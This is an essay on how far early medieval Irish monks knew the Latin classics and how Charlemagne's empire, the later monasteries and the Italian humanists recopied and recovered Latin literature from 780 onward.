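Ireland did have a reputation for learning. Agilbert, a Frank who later became a bishop in England, went there to study, and in 656 the bishop of Poitiers took the young Frankish prince Dagobert there. The convent of Nivelles, in what is now Belgium, imported Irish books and perhaps Irish teachers. Bede praised the Irish for educating many English students at their own expense. But nearly everything he reports about Irish learning concerns Scripture.

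Aldhelm, an English abbot and poet of the late seventh century, is the best witness to a wider curriculum. He probably had an Irish teacher, and he thought Irish scholars overrated, but he credited them with skill in grammar, biblical interpretation, geometry and physics. When his pupil Wihtfrith planned to study in Ireland, Aldhelm asked him what good it would do the faith to read about "base Proserpina", or about Hermione, the daughter of Helen of Troy, who exchanged one husband for another. Herren considers this remarkable evidence that the Irish were interested in classical myths. But Aldhelm did not name any ancient author they read, and a teacher could have learned the myths from Servius, a late Roman commentator on Virgil who retold many of them at length.

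Between about 725 and 775, foreign reports of Irish learning almost disappear, and few Latin works from Ireland can be dated to those years. Viking raids began only at the end of the century, so they cannot explain the gap. Herren thinks Irish scholars were turning from Latin to Irish. The traveller Aethicus, whom Herren places in this period, complained that he found "teachers without learning" in Ireland.

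### Quotations from Virgil

Writers who know a poet well usually echo him. Leaving aside the poems under Columbanus's name, Herren found that Irish writers of the sixth to eighth centuries show signs of knowing only one older pagan author, Virgil, and the signs are few. The best example is in Muirchú's Life of Saint Patrick, from the late seventh century. Virgil wrote that night rushes down and embraces the earth with dusky wings. Muirchú reused nearly the whole line in the negative to describe a night when darkness did not fall.

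Other echoes of Virgil are weaker. Adomnán, abbot of Iona and biographer of Saint Columba, mentions three-forked tongues, as Virgil does, but the phrase also occurs in Pliny's *Natural History*, which the Irish had. The eccentric grammarian Virgilius Maro quotes a parody of a line in which Virgil mocks two bad poets, Bavius and Maevius. In the parody, whoever does not love honeycomb hates the songs of Maevius. Herren thinks the grammarian found the parody in a commentary now lost.

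These scraps neither prove nor rule out that a copy of Virgil circulated in Ireland. Herren admitted that, by tests this strict, Bede would not count as a reader of Virgil either. The evidence for Horace, Ovid and Cicero is even weaker.

### Classical metre and the poems of Columbanus

Classical Latin verse arranges long and short syllables in fixed patterns. A poet whose first language was not Latin had to learn vowel lengths from a teacher or wide reading, so correct verse is fairly good evidence of classical training.

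Irish writers before the late eighth century left hardly any verse in classical metres. Virgilius Maro used the Roman terms for metre, but his example verses depend on stress or syllable count. Cellanus, the Irish abbot of Péronne in northern France, is named in a poem in hexameters, the metre of Virgil's epic, but he may not have written it. According to *Cellanus of Peronne*, the poem says that he ordered the verses, which may mean only that he commissioned them, and both Herren and the Latinist Michael Lapidge came to think that he was not the author. Aldhelm wrote much hexameter verse, but he had learned metre from Hadrian, a teacher of African origin who came to England from Italy. The first Irishmen who certainly composed long poems in classical metres belonged to Charlemagne's circle at the end of the eighth century.

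This leaves Columbanus, the founder of Luxeuil and Bobbio, who grew up in Ireland in the sixth century and died in 615. Three accomplished poems to friends called Hunaldus, Sethus and Fidolius survive under his name. Their author knew Virgil, Horace and Ovid at first hand. J. W. Smit showed that the classical echoes scholars had found in Columbanus's letters could have come from the letters of Saint Jerome or from common Latin figures of speech. According to Herren, almost the entire case for a genuine classical tradition in early Ireland therefore rests on the three poems.

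In 1977 Lapidge argued that another Columbanus wrote them late in the eighth century. He concentrated on the poem to Fidolius and gave four kinds of evidence:

- **Form.** The poem is a letter in adonics, very short lines of five syllables. Ennodius, a bishop of Pavia who died in 521, was the first known writer of letters in this form. His works seem to have survived only in Italy until Paul the Deacon, an Italian scholar, brought them to Charlemagne's court. Paul and his English colleague Alcuin both wrote in adonics, and their poems share vocabulary with the one to Fidolius.
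- **Sources.** The poet gives eight examples of the harm that love of gold has done. Lapidge traced them to a fourth-century poem on gold by Tiberianus and to a collection of myths by an unknown compiler, called the First Vatican Mythographer. The collection depends on Isidore's *Etymologies*, which was still unfinished when Isidore died in 636, two decades after Columbanus.
- **Manuscripts.** The oldest copy dates from about 790.
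- **Recipients.** Fidolius was a very rare name. Lapidge found a priest and monk called Fidolius in the household of Virgil, the Irish bishop of Salzburg from 767 to 784. He also found a monk of St Gall called Hunolt, who could be the Hunaldus of the second poem.

Lapidge's candidate for the author was an abbot of Saint-Trond, in present-day Belgium, who was also called Columbanus.

Herren thought in 1981 that this made a late date highly probable, but he listed several doubts. The older Columbanus could have read Ennodius in Italy. He could also have found the myths in some other book, since a poet's source for a story is much harder to prove than his source for a phrase. And a manuscript of about 790 might contain a poem of any earlier date. Herren leaned toward the eighth century because the older Columbanus had no followers as a poet. If so influential a man had written classical verse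 and kept the poets in his library at Bobbio, some Irish writer of the next 150 years should have imitated him. Even Jonas, the Bobbio monk who wrote his biography, shows no trace of classical reading.

In 1997 Lapidge added that Columbanus's undisputed works show that he did not know which Latin syllables were long, and so could not have written hexameters. Herren replied in 2001 that Columbanus had some twenty years in Gaul and Italy to learn. He also questioned Lapidge's early date for the collection of myths, and pointed out that nobody knows of any writings by the abbot of Saint-Trond. In his view, the poems' attacks on avarice agree well with the saint's other works. The question of authorship remains open.

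The answer matters less to the rescue story than it seems, because neither possibility is evidence that there was a copy of Horace in sixth-century Ireland. If the abbot of Saint-Trond wrote the poems, they are evidence about Charlemagne's age. If the saint did, the most plausible defence of his authorship is that he learned the necessary skill on the Continent.

### The scholars who were supposed to have fled Gaul

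The Leiden manuscript's note about learned men who fled overseas from the Huns would explain how classical books could have reached Ireland before it had monasteries. Meyer relied heavily on the note. He believed the Irish had studied Plautus, Horace, Ovid, Persius and Sallust, and he wondered whether a late Roman fragment of Virgil at the abbey of St Gall had gone to Ireland with a refugee and come back with a missionary. He offered no evidence for the journey, and since the script is Continental, the book may never have left the Continent.

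Herren objects mainly that the refugees left no trace. He could not imagine why men who were neither missionaries nor monks would have gone to fifth-century Ireland, which had no towns and, even at the end of the century, probably no schools or monasteries. The one refugee Zimmer named, Virgilius Maro, lived two centuries too late, and his classical culture was shallow. Brian James Stone's *Learning in Ireland in the Sixth through the Eighth Centuries* still treats the wider question of early classical learning as open.

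Early Irish monks had few classical books for several reasons. By the time their schools opened in the sixth century, a real education in the Roman poets was hard to get anywhere in Europe, and teachers on the Continent relied on grammars and commentaries too. The first Irish travellers mostly went to rural districts in Scotland, Wales, Picardy, the Vosges and Switzerland, far from the Mediterranean centres. Disputes over the date of Easter also kept relations with Rome cool, while the English, who were on better terms with Rome, received teachers and books from there. The distance that protected Ireland from the armies of the fifth century also limited which books arrived.

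### Greek letters and short prayers

Esposito concluded in 1912 that Irish monks and scholars knew almost no Greek. Berschin mostly agrees but thinks the small traces of Greek deserve more attention, because they appear almost nowhere else in the West in this period.

Many of the traces of Greek are ornamental. A scribe who copied Adomnán's *Life of Columba* on Iona before 713 marked the end of the second book with a Latin phrase in Greek letters and wrote the Lord's Prayer in Greek on the last page. A gospel fragment from Northumbria has the Greek prayer in Roman letters, and the *Book of Armagh*, from about 807, has the Latin prayer in Greek letters. Irish poems and hymns contain occasional Greek words. A carved slab at Fahan Mura, in the north of Ireland, has a short Greek formula praising the Trinity. Its discoverer connected the wording with a church council of 633, but Berschin prefers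 a date in the eighth century.

Irish scholars also liked to give a word in the three sacred languages, Hebrew, Greek and Latin. Columbanus did this with his own name, which means "dove", in a letter to the pope. Another Irish writer tried it with the persons of the Trinity in a treatise on numbers. His Greek word for "son" was Aramaic, and he admitted that he had not yet found the Greek for "spirit".

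Esposito thought a reader could have picked up this vocabulary from the textbooks and word lists of the time. Berschin agrees about the sources, which included Jerome, Macrobius, Priscian and Isidore. Irish monks learned all or part of the Greek alphabet, collected words and knew a few short liturgical pieces. They did not read Homer or Plato, and they could not have understood a long Greek text that was new to them, so Firmin-Didot was wrong to picture them as devoted to Plato. Still, their curiosity about languages gave them an advantage when they reached places with better books and teachers.

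### The books the Irish did have

Herren's survey ends with a provisional list of the classical and secular works that the Irish knew before about 800. He put a question mark beside an entry if the evidence for it came only from the ninth century or from writers who had worked largely abroad.

| Kind of book | Entries | Marked doubtful | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical poets and literary texts | 0 | 0 | None known directly |
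| Encyclopedias | 3 | 1 | Isidore's *Etymologies*, Pliny's *Natural History* |
| Science and technical subjects | 4 | 2 | Isidore on nature, Vegetius on warfare |
| Geography | 6 | 2 | Orosius, Solinus |
| History | 14 | 4 | Eusebius, Prosper, Gildas |
| Grammar | 18 | 1 | Donatus, Priscian, Charisius |
| Commentaries on classical works | 8 | 1 | Servius, Philargyrius, Macrobius's *Saturnalia* |

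Most of these books date from the fourth century or later. The main exception is Pliny's first-century encyclopedia, which the Irish used for facts about the world. Neither the Irish nor the English knew Cassiodorus's *Institutiones*, which was less immediately useful to a teacher than a textbook.

Isidore's *Etymologies* was the most influential of these works and reached Ireland very early, perhaps before 650. Scholars generally agree that it came directly from Spain, and Herren suggests that other books travelled the same way. Some of these books went on from Ireland to England. Aldhelm almost certainly got his Isidore from the Irish, and Bede probably got from them his Pliny and his copy of Macrobius's *Saturnalia*, a long late Roman discussion of Virgil and antiquities. Herren concludes that the flowering of learning in early eighth-century Northumbria was due in large part to books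 from Ireland and Iona.

Grammar was the main Irish speciality. Irish does not descend from Latin, so monks in Ireland needed textbooks to learn Latin. They also debated speculative questions about grammar and compared Latin with Irish. Ireland produced its own grammarians, such as Malsachanus, who drew on at least six earlier authorities. Three fine ninth-century Irish copies of Priscian, the fullest of the Roman grammarians, survive at Karlsruhe, St Gall and Leiden.

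A few texts survived because Irish scholars took an interest in them. Apart from extracts, Charisius's fourth-century grammar survived in only one manuscript, which is of Irish origin and comes from Bobbio. Irish centres on the Continent also preserved extracts from Macrobius's comparison of the Greek and Latin verb. A Bobbio scribe, probably Irish, copied the only surviving text of the *Appendix Probi*, which includes a list of common mistakes in Latin and is valuable to historians of the Romance languages.

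The clearest case is Philargyrius's commentary on Virgil, which Herren is certain would have perished without the Irish. In the late seventh or early eighth century, Irish scholars collected notes on Virgil's shorter poems from Philargyrius and Servius. One compiler wrote that he had gathered everything from the Romans' commentaries. In two of the manuscripts, a note on the line about Bavius and Maevius reads, "About Maevius I have found nothing, as Adananus says." Adananus may be Adomnán of Iona, since no other learned man of that name is known. Some of the manuscripts also have notes in early Irish.

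Irish scholars preserved a commentary on Virgil's poems, which is strange because they had apparently not read the poems. Herren's explanation is that they used the commentary for other subjects. A commentator on Virgil explains rare words, places, stars, winds and myths, and a teacher with few books could use these notes to teach any of those topics. The geographer Dicuil, for example, took material from Priscian's grammatical exercises on twelve lines of the *Aeneid*.

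Other claims of Irish rescue are less secure. Scholars have argued that another commentary on Virgil, by Tiberius Claudius Donatus, came through Ireland. Their evidence is "Insular symptoms", scribal features that suggest an Irish or British exemplar. Ralph O'Connor's chapter *Irish narrative literature and the Classical tradition, 900–1300* (2023, first printed in 2014) warns that many such features could come from much earlier Continental copies. This weakens cases that depend on spelling alone, but not the case for Philargyrius, whose manuscripts contain notes in Irish.

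### Calendars and geography

Easter falls on a Sunday after the first full moon of spring, so churches had to reconcile the months of the moon with the year of the sun. Different tables gave different dates, and Irish clergy argued about them with Rome and with one another. A monk needed arithmetic and some astronomy to take part in these disputes. This study, called computus, led the Irish to Pliny and to Isidore's book on nature, and they seem to have made their own version of Isidore's book.

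Geography was closely related. The "geometry" that foreigners admired in Ireland was probably the measurement of the earth and had little to do with Euclid. Herren even says that the Irish "monopolized geographical literature" in this period. Adomnán wrote a book on the holy places of Palestine, which Bede excerpted. Dicuil, who worked among the Franks in the early ninth century, combined Roman authorities with reports of his own travels in the islands north of Britain and Ireland. So the Irish added to what they inherited, and monks who had sailed to remote islands knew more about them than Pliny did.

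### Literature in Irish, and the later case for classical reading

The Irish began to write in their own language earlier than almost any other people in western Europe. *Auraicept na nÉces* ("The Scholars' Primer") applies the methods of Latin grammar to Irish and may go back in part to the seventh century. Learned men continued to write in both languages, though Johnston emphasises in *Literacy and Identity in Early Medieval Ireland* that the vast majority of people could read neither language.

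The main challenge to Herren's conclusions is based on the classical stories that Irish writers retold in Irish prose from the tenth century onwards. *Classical Literature in Medieval Irish Narrative* (2015), a review of the Cambridge volume edited by O'Connor, gives a rough chronology. A version of the fall of Troy and a book about Alexander the Great existed by the end of the tenth century. Versions of the *Aeneid*, Lucan's poem on the civil war and Statius's poem on Thebes followed in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, and a very free tale of Ulysses came somewhat later.

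Brent Miles argued in a 2011 book that the Irish could write these works because they had studied the Latin classics continuously since their conversion. *Classical antiquity and medieval Ireland* (2025), a review of a later anthology, reports his view that Irish libraries remained well stocked even after the Viking raids. On this account, Ireland never had a classical revival, because nothing had been lost.

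If Miles is right, Herren's zero for classical poets is wrong. But most of the texts Miles studied date from after 1000, when Irish scholars had been in contact with Frankish libraries for two hundred years. His early evidence includes the *Hisperica Famina*, a set of extravagant Latin showpieces from the mid-seventh century, in which he finds imitations of Virgil's similes and battle scenes. Herren, who edited the work, had also noticed echoes of Virgil, but by 1981 he no longer thought they had to come from reading Virgil directly. Miles, who calls Herren's survey invaluable, gives a reason for caution himself in *Classical Learning in Medieval Ireland* (2012). Favourite Christian poets such as Caelius Sedulius also wrote in Virgil's manner, he points out, so Irish readers may not have felt much difference between pagan and Christian Latin. A student could therefore have absorbed some of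 Virgil's style from a Christian poet.

O'Connor largely agrees with Herren on the early period. He finds little evidence that the Irish worked with complete classical poems before the tenth century, but he ranks their range of commentaries, grammars and encyclopedias among the widest in Europe. He calls the story that the Irish "saved civilization" too simple and chauvinistic, because it leaves out the Frankish, Italian, German and other scholars who did the same work.

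The newest study is Brigid Ehrmantraut's, from 2025. According to *Classical myth in medieval Ireland*, a review published in July 2026, she shows that Irish monks in the seventh century were already explaining the names of Greek and Roman gods in notes on Latin poems, using methods they had learned from Isidore. This fits Herren's picture of scholars who knew the myths through commentaries. The reviewer nevertheless ends by repeating Kenneth Clark's claim that Irish monasteries were crucial in conserving classical culture.

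The Irish retellings only weakly support that claim. The Irish *Civil War* enlarges Lucan's battles, cuts much of the philosophy and politics, and fits the war into Christian history. It shows how much an Irish audience could enjoy a Roman subject, but nobody could have recovered Lucan's Latin from it.

### Irish monasteries and scholars on the Continent

*Lacuna in Irish historiography* describes two phases of Irish influence on the Continent. In the first phase, the emigrants were mostly ascetics who left home as a form of religious exile and founded monasteries. Columba settled on Iona, off the west coast of Scotland, while Columbanus and others went to Gaul, Germany and Italy. Bobbio is well known for the classical books its scribes erased, but it also gave Irish teachers a base in Italy, close to older libraries. In the second phase, from the mid-eighth century until the end of the tenth,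 scholars and theologians went abroad to seek the patronage of Frankish kings and bishops.

These later emigrants did handle classical texts, and their work is one of Herren's six supports for the belief that Ireland had such texts all along. He quotes Ludwig Bieler, who believed that the Irish studied Horace early on, as admitting that Irish scribes made very few of the surviving classical copies, and made those few on the Continent. Only one surviving Irish manuscript contains a substantial collection of complete classical works. Now at Bern, it dates from the late ninth or early tenth century and has almost all of Horace, selections from Ovid, and Servius's commentary on Virgil. Mirella Ferrari attributes the collection to a group of Irishmen in northern Italy. An Irish reader wrote "like mac Ciallain" beside the story of the Sibyl, who would live long if she left her island and never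 saw it again. The reader was probably thinking of a countryman in exile.

It is also uncertain whether Irish scribes copied Petronius. Manuel Díaz y Díaz argued that the copy of *Trimalchio's Dinner*, the longest surviving episode of Petronius's novel, descends from an Irish manuscript. Herren agrees that the manuscript came from Britain or Ireland but thinks it was probably English, since readers in England knew the episode in the twelfth century.

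Sedulius Scottus, who taught at Liège in the mid-ninth century, left a notebook of extracts that helps to distinguish the texts an Irish scholar might have brought with him from those he found on the Continent. It includes passages from Vegetius, Orosius and Macrobius, which Herren thinks probably came from Irish copies, because other evidence shows that the Irish had known these writers for a century or more. It also includes parts of Cicero's speeches and works on rhetoric. No earlier Irish writer shows any knowledge of the speeches, so Sedulius must have found them in a Continental library or learned of them from Continental scholars.

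The same division applies, with less certainty, to other books. Dungal, an Irish scholar of the early ninth century, was among the first to cite Macrobius's commentary on Cicero's *Dream of Scipio*, and Herren suspects that the Irish had helped to preserve Macrobius's works in general. Martianus Capella's allegorical handbook of the liberal arts disappears from the Continental record after Isidore, and the earliest commentaries on it are by Irishmen, one of them traditionally identified as John Scottus Eriugena. Herren speculates that for a time Martianus may have had readers only in Ireland. However, the Irish probably learned of the poems in Boethius's *Consolation of Philosophy* from English colleagues abroad.

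Eriugena is the most impressive example of what an Irish scholar could do with better resources. At the court of the Frankish king Charles the Bald, he translated difficult works of Greek theology into Latin. Berschin is certain that the Irish habit of collecting Greek words prepared him for this work, but Irish monasteries could not have supplied the texts.

Herren dates serious Irish study of the pagan classics to after the mid-ninth century. By then, scribes in Charlemagne's empire had copied most of the major Latin poets and distributed the copies among its leading libraries.

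## How Charlemagne's empire recopied Latin literature, 780 to 900, and what followed

Alcuin, the scholar who organized Charlemagne's schools, came from York, which had one of the richest libraries in eighth-century Europe. The first mission from Rome had reached the English only in 597, so their churchmen had to get nearly all their books from overseas, as the Irish did, but unlike the Irish they kept going to Italy for them.

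### English libraries and the journeys that filled them

In 668 Theodore of Tarsus, a Greek, and Hadrian, who taught Aldhelm classical metre, led a second mission from Rome to England. Reynolds and Wilson assume that they brought many Latin and Greek books, probably including pagan ones, but no details survive. Benedict Biscop, who founded the twin Northumbrian monasteries of Wearmouth and Jarrow in 674 and 682, made six trips to Italy. Bede wrote that Biscop came home from the fifth with countless books of every kind. McKitterick's *Roman Books and the Papal Library in the Early Middle Ages* quotes Bede's explanation that Biscop had bought his books at a fitting price or received them as gifts from friends. Bede apparently never left Northumbria, and Biscop's books made his scholarship possible.

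Other people went to Rome for books, mostly Christian ones. Around 650 the Spanish scholar Taio of Saragossa travelled there to copy works by Pope Gregory the Great that Spain lacked. A Frankish abbot sent his nephew for relics, and the nephew also brought back biblical texts and more of Gregory's works.

In a poem about the library at York, Alcuin names many theologians, as well as Virgil, Statius, Lucan, Cicero, Pliny and "Pompeius", by which he must have meant Justinus's abridgement of a world history by Pompeius Trogus. York may have had other works too, since some authors' names would not have fit the poem's metre. Three eighth-century English manuscripts confirm that such texts passed through the country. They contain part of Pliny's encyclopedia, two leaves of Justinus, and excerpts from Servius's commentary on the *Aeneid*.

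A missionary probably carried the Justinus to the Continent. English monks had followed the Irish abroad from 690, and their circle founded Fulda in 744 and Hersfeld around 770, both in Germany. Boniface, the most influential of them, repeatedly asked for books in his letters.

These exports became important when Viking raids and other disorders devastated England's stock of classical books in the ninth century. English libraries had originally depended on Italy for their books, but when abbeys rebuilt their collections in the tenth century, they imported books from Frankish houses such as Fleury and Corbie. According to Campus Mawrtius' *The Survival of Classical Texts (2)* (2006), which summarizes an essay by L. D. Reynolds, the abbeys acquired much more ancient poetry than prose.

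### A ruler who needed clergy with good Latin

Charlemagne ruled the Franks from 768 to 814, and his empire came to stretch from the Elbe to the Ebro and from Calais to Rome. He needed many trained priests and officials to govern it, and only the Church could train them. But many of the clergy were too poorly educated to do so. Boniface had heard one priest baptize in the name of "the fatherland and the daughter" because he got the Latin endings for "father" and "son" wrong. One sermon writer thought Venus was a man.

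Charlemagne wrote in a general letter that he wanted to restore learning, which his ancestors' idleness had almost wiped out. In 782 he invited Alcuin to run his palace school and advise him on education. An imperial edict required monasteries and cathedrals to keep schools. Alcuin's teaching was elementary and aimed at basic literacy rather than the study of literature. The little it took from the classics served a Christian purpose.

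The books made in Charlemagne's reign reflect these priorities. Ganz (2015), in *Carolingian Manuscripts*, reviewed the last volume of the palaeographer Bernhard Bischoff's catalogue of ninth-century manuscripts and found about 350 in it from Charlemagne's time. They include 29 books of canon law, 22 manuscripts of Augustine, 21 copies of the complete Bible, the Prophets or the Psalter, 20 manuscripts of Jerome's commentaries, 17 books with the lives of one or more saints, 15 grammars and 13 Gospel books. Ganz's summary mentions no pagan poet. He concludes that Charlemagne and his advisers wanted better Latin and a church that knew its history and law and could explain the Bible.

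Scribes copied classical authors partly for use in schools. Kwakkel, in *Manuscripts of the Latin Classics 800-1200*, thinks scribes made most of the surviving copies from those centuries for teaching, although much of his evidence comes from after 1000. The court also attracted people who read Roman poetry for pleasure, including Paul the Deacon and Peter of Pisa from Italy, the poet Theodulf from Spain, and Dungal from Ireland. Without such readers, there would have been little reason for a programme designed to produce competent priests to include Martial's epigrams or Tibullus's love poems.

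### Old books from Italy, a palace library and a common script

Scribes needed older copies to work from. Hardly anyone had copied the classics for two centuries, so many of these copies must have been Roman books three or four hundred years old. Reynolds and Wilson think that Ireland, England, Spain and Gaul together supplied few of them compared with Italy. Books came from Rome and Campania, and apparently above all from Ravenna, which Charlemagne's forces had captured. In the essay quoted in *The Survival of Classical Texts*, Reynolds admits that it is often impossible to prove that a particular text came from Italy.

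A manuscript now in Berlin contains a list of remarkably rare works, which Reynolds and Wilson take to be a partial catalogue of Charlemagne's court library in about 790. It includes the following:

- Lucan, Terence, Juvenal, Martial, Tibullus and Claudian
- Statius's *Thebaid* and Horace's *Art of Poetry*
- speeches by Cicero, among them those against Verres and Catiline
- speeches that someone had extracted from the works of Sallust

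The connection with the court is an inference, and specialists have since revisited it. A bibliography from Verona's cathedral library, the Biblioteca Capitolare (2025), includes articles on the list from 1995 and 2001. The best argument for the connection is that many of the works on the list soon turn up at abbeys on good terms with the court, whose abbots could have copies made from the palace's books, as could friendly bishops. Corbie, in northern France, copied a strikingly similar selection around the middle of the ninth century. Its scribes also made the only manuscript of the speeches and letters from Sallust's *Histories*, the work that a scribe in Gaul had erased to make room for Jerome. Three of Cicero's speeches on the list reappear together in a book from Tours, where Alcuin was abbot from 796 to 804.

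The copies were easier to read than the originals. Roman scribes had written literary books in capitals or rounded letters called uncials, usually without spaces between words. In the seventh and eighth centuries, monasteries experimented with smaller and more economical scripts. These differed so much between regions that a reader trained in one could struggle with another. The script now called Caroline minuscule has separate, rounded and regular small letters. It first appears in developed form in Bibles that Corbie made under Abbot Maurdramn between 772 and 780, before Alcuin arrived. Ganz stresses that it grew out of many local developments and had no single model. Even so, it spread across the empire within a few decades, and Charlemagne and Alcuin probably encouraged its use.

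Reynolds suggests that an unfamiliar script could hinder a text's spread. This might help explain why Ireland and Spain contributed relatively little, and why texts in the script of southern Italy were slow to travel north. Around 1400, scholars in Florence revived Caroline minuscule for their own books, and early printers based roman type on the revived script.

### Livy's history, decade by decade

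Livy's history of Rome shows how these steps worked and how easily they could fail. The history circulated in groups of ten books, called decades, and each decade survived or was lost separately. The third covers the war against Hannibal. All its complete surviving manuscripts descend from one codex in uncials, which Italian scribes wrote in the fifth century, probably at Rome.

In about 800, monks at the abbey of St Martin in Tours made a 258-leaf copy. Eight scribes shared the work and signed their sections: Gyslarius, Aldo, Fredegaudus, Nauto, Theogrimnus, Theodegrimnus, Ansoaldus and Landemarus. The section with Landemarus's name is in two different hands, so he seems to have had help. Coenotur's *Rom, Vat., Reg. Lat. 762*, an entry in an online catalogue of Tours manuscripts, places the copy at St Martin's with certainty because the same names occur in a register of monks at St Gall.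 It favours a date around Alcuin's death in 804. Other names in the book probably belong to later scribes who were assigned parts of it to copy.

A second copy followed around the middle of the century, most of it written by one scribe. The scholar E. K. Rand thought it came from Tours and dated it to the tenth century, but Bischoff recognised the style of script used at Corbie under its librarian Hadoard. Coenotur's *Florenz, Laur., LXIII 20* also calls Tours very unlikely.

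Reynolds and Wilson suspect that the fifth-century codex was kept at the palace, because two abbeys with links to the court copied it. This is plausible, but Coenotur's *Paris, BnF, Latin 5730* reports one scholar's view that the codex went first to Corbie and another's that it was at Tours as early as the eighth century. If it was already at Tours when Alcuin became abbot, the court may have prompted the copying without providing the codex.

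Editors do not need the Tours copy because the fifth-century codex still exists. In 1910, F. W. Shipley valued the copy only as evidence of how scribes worked. But nobody in 800 could have known which of the two books would last. The fourteenth-century poet Petrarch owned an Italian manuscript of about 1200 that descended from the old codex. He added the first and fourth decades to it, copying parts himself, and corrected the text from other manuscripts.

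Livy's fourth decade came closer to being lost. In the late tenth century the emperor Otto III acquired a fifth-century manuscript of it at Piacenza and took it to Germany. Scribes made at least two copies before someone cut up the original, and a few strips remain because a bookbinder used them to strengthen a binding. Five books of the fifth decade survived only in a fifth-century manuscript that nobody copied during the Middle Ages. The scholar Simon Grynaeus found it at the abbey of Lorsch in 1527. In all, 35 of Livy's 142 books survive.

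### How much the scribes copied

Declercq, in *Comment on "How Science Survived"*, cites counts of about 500 surviving manuscripts from the period 500 to 750 and about 7,000 from the Carolingian empire between 751 and 900. The average rises from about two per year to about 47.

The difference in production was probably smaller than this. Declercq points out that the new script soon made older ones hard to read, and that most of the earlier manuscripts then disappeared. A monk who had a fresh copy of Augustine in clear minuscule had little reason to keep a worn one in a script he could barely read. The reform therefore contributed to the loss of some earlier books, which makes the increase look larger in the statistics. But these losses cannot explain the whole rise. Charlemagne's empire had about 180 cathedrals and 700 monasteries, and the edict on schools gave all of them a reason to own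 books.

Bischoff distinguished about a hundred Carolingian writing centres, although he could not say where more than half of them were. The volume that Ganz reviewed attributes 225 manuscripts to St Gall, 172 to Corbie, 146 to Reims and 137 to Tours.

Interest in the classics varied widely among these places. In a short period after 850, Corbie copied Livy, Caesar's *Gallic War*, Terence, Martial, some of Ovid's love poetry and a large set of Cicero's philosophical works. Reims copied more canon law than any other centre but comparatively few classical texts. Butterfield's *Classical Manuscripts at St Gall and Reichenau* examines the libraries of two neighbouring abbeys that exchanged books. Reichenau's ninth-century catalogue includes Ovid, Juvenal, Sallust, Seneca and Vitruvius. St Gall's main ninth-century catalogue has only two works with any classical content, Servius's commentary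 on Virgil and the abridged history by Justinus, though Abbot Grimald gave the abbey his own copy of Virgil.

Lupus, abbot of Ferrières from 842 to 862, wrote to Tours, York and the pope in search of books. He often asked for works he already had, so that he could compare the copies and correct his own. In 847 he told a monk at Prüm that he would have the monk's manuscript of Cicero's letters checked against the one at Ferrières, hoping to recover the correct text from both. Mariken Teeuwen, in a chapter of Kwakkel's collection, describes the small signs, such as a group of three dots, that Lupus put beside doubtful words. He could compare copies only because several abbeys now owned the same text and lent each other books.

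### Works that depended on one copy

By 900, so many libraries had copies of Virgil, Terence, Lucan, Juvenal and Horace's satires that no single fire could endanger these works. Tacitus, Petronius, Cicero's letters and the historian Ammianus Marcellinus existed in very few copies. Catullus, Propertius and several others had hardly any readers, and some of their works survived in only one manuscript.

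Copying a work once did not protect it permanently. Lucretius's long poem on atoms and the universe survives in two complete ninth-century manuscripts. The scribe of the earlier one left gaps where he could not supply the text, and Dungal filled them in. The poem then almost disappeared from use for more than five hundred years.

The empire that had started the revival was also breaking up. Charlemagne's grandsons divided it in 843, and Vikings, Saracens and Hungarians sacked monasteries. Fewer classical manuscripts date from the tenth century than from the ninth, but the monastic and cathedral schools continued, and rulers still collected books. Besides his Livy, Otto III probably acquired volumes that had belonged to Charlemagne's son Louis.

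Under Abbot Desiderius (1058–1087) and for some years afterwards, the southern Italian abbey of Montecassino and its allied houses copied several texts that nobody elsewhere seems to have had. They included Tacitus's *Histories* and the later books of his *Annals*, Apuleius's novel *The Golden Ass*, Seneca's *Dialogues*, Varro's work on the Latin language, and about thirty lines of Juvenal found in no other manuscript. The monks wrote in the local script, and few readers outside the region learned of these texts before the fourteenth century.

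Italian judges, notaries and secretaries, whom historians call humanists, did more than monks to put these rare works into general circulation. From the late thirteenth century, they searched old libraries for forgotten books. Poggio Bracciolini, a papal secretary, had the best opportunity because the Council of Constance brought the pope's court to southern Germany from 1414 to 1417, close to many old abbeys, which he visited in his free time. At Cluny in 1415 he found two unknown speeches by Cicero. The next year at St Gall, he and three friends found a complete Quintilian, which earlier scholars had known only from damaged copies. In 1417 he found Lucretius, eight more speeches by Cicero, and the *Silvae* of Statius. All surviving manuscripts of the *Silvae* descend from the copy made for him.

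| Work | Where the key copy was | How it reached wider readers |
|---|---|---|
| Catullus | Verona | Local scholars knew it by the early fourteenth century |
| Tacitus, later *Annals* and *Histories* | Montecassino | Humanists had the manuscript in Florence within decades of its discovery in the fourteenth century |
| Tacitus, shorter works | Hersfeld | Poggio knew of it by 1425, and it reached Rome in 1455 |
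| Tacitus, *Annals* 1–6 | Corvey | Someone stole it, and it was in Rome in 1508 |
| Livy, books 41–45 | Lorsch | Grynaeus found it in 1527 |

Humanists lost manuscripts as well. Once they had a good copy, they often took little interest in the old book it came from. The Cluny manuscript of Cicero and the Verona manuscript of Catullus both perished. Poggio had a copy made of Petronius's *Trimalchio's Dinner*, and its descendant disappeared while on loan to his friend Niccolò Niccoli, then turned up in Dalmatia in about 1650. Printers could be just as careless with manuscripts that abbeys lent them. But most Latin authors were in print by 1500, according to Campus Mawrtius. With hundreds of identical copies in circulation, the loss of one manuscript no longer threatened a text in the same way.

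### Monasteries or government?

Butterfield credits the monasteries with preserving Latin literature. He writes that its survival between the end of the western empire and the Italian Renaissance depended almost entirely on Christian institutions, and that few did as much for it as St Gall and Reichenau. The chronology supports him. Charlemagne's empire broke up within thirty years of his death, while the great abbeys kept their books for centuries. Lorsch kept its Livy although no one there seems to have wanted a copy. Montecassino rescued Tacitus and Apuleius more than two hundred years after Charlemagne, without prompting from any emperor's school programme. Bobbio had been collecting classical texts since long before Charlemagne's reign.

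The argument for crediting the government with the recopying rests mainly on dates. By 780, monasteries had existed in Italy and Gaul for more than two centuries. They had scribes, parchment and Roman books, yet from 550 to 750 they copied almost no classical literature and erased a good deal of it. The copying began when Charlemagne ordered schools to be set up, hired teachers from abroad and conquered the part of Italy with the most old books. The abbeys with the best classical collections also tended to have close ties to him. Lorsch received his special patronage, and his adviser was abbot of Tours. Even the English missions in Germany had relied on Frankish rulers for help.

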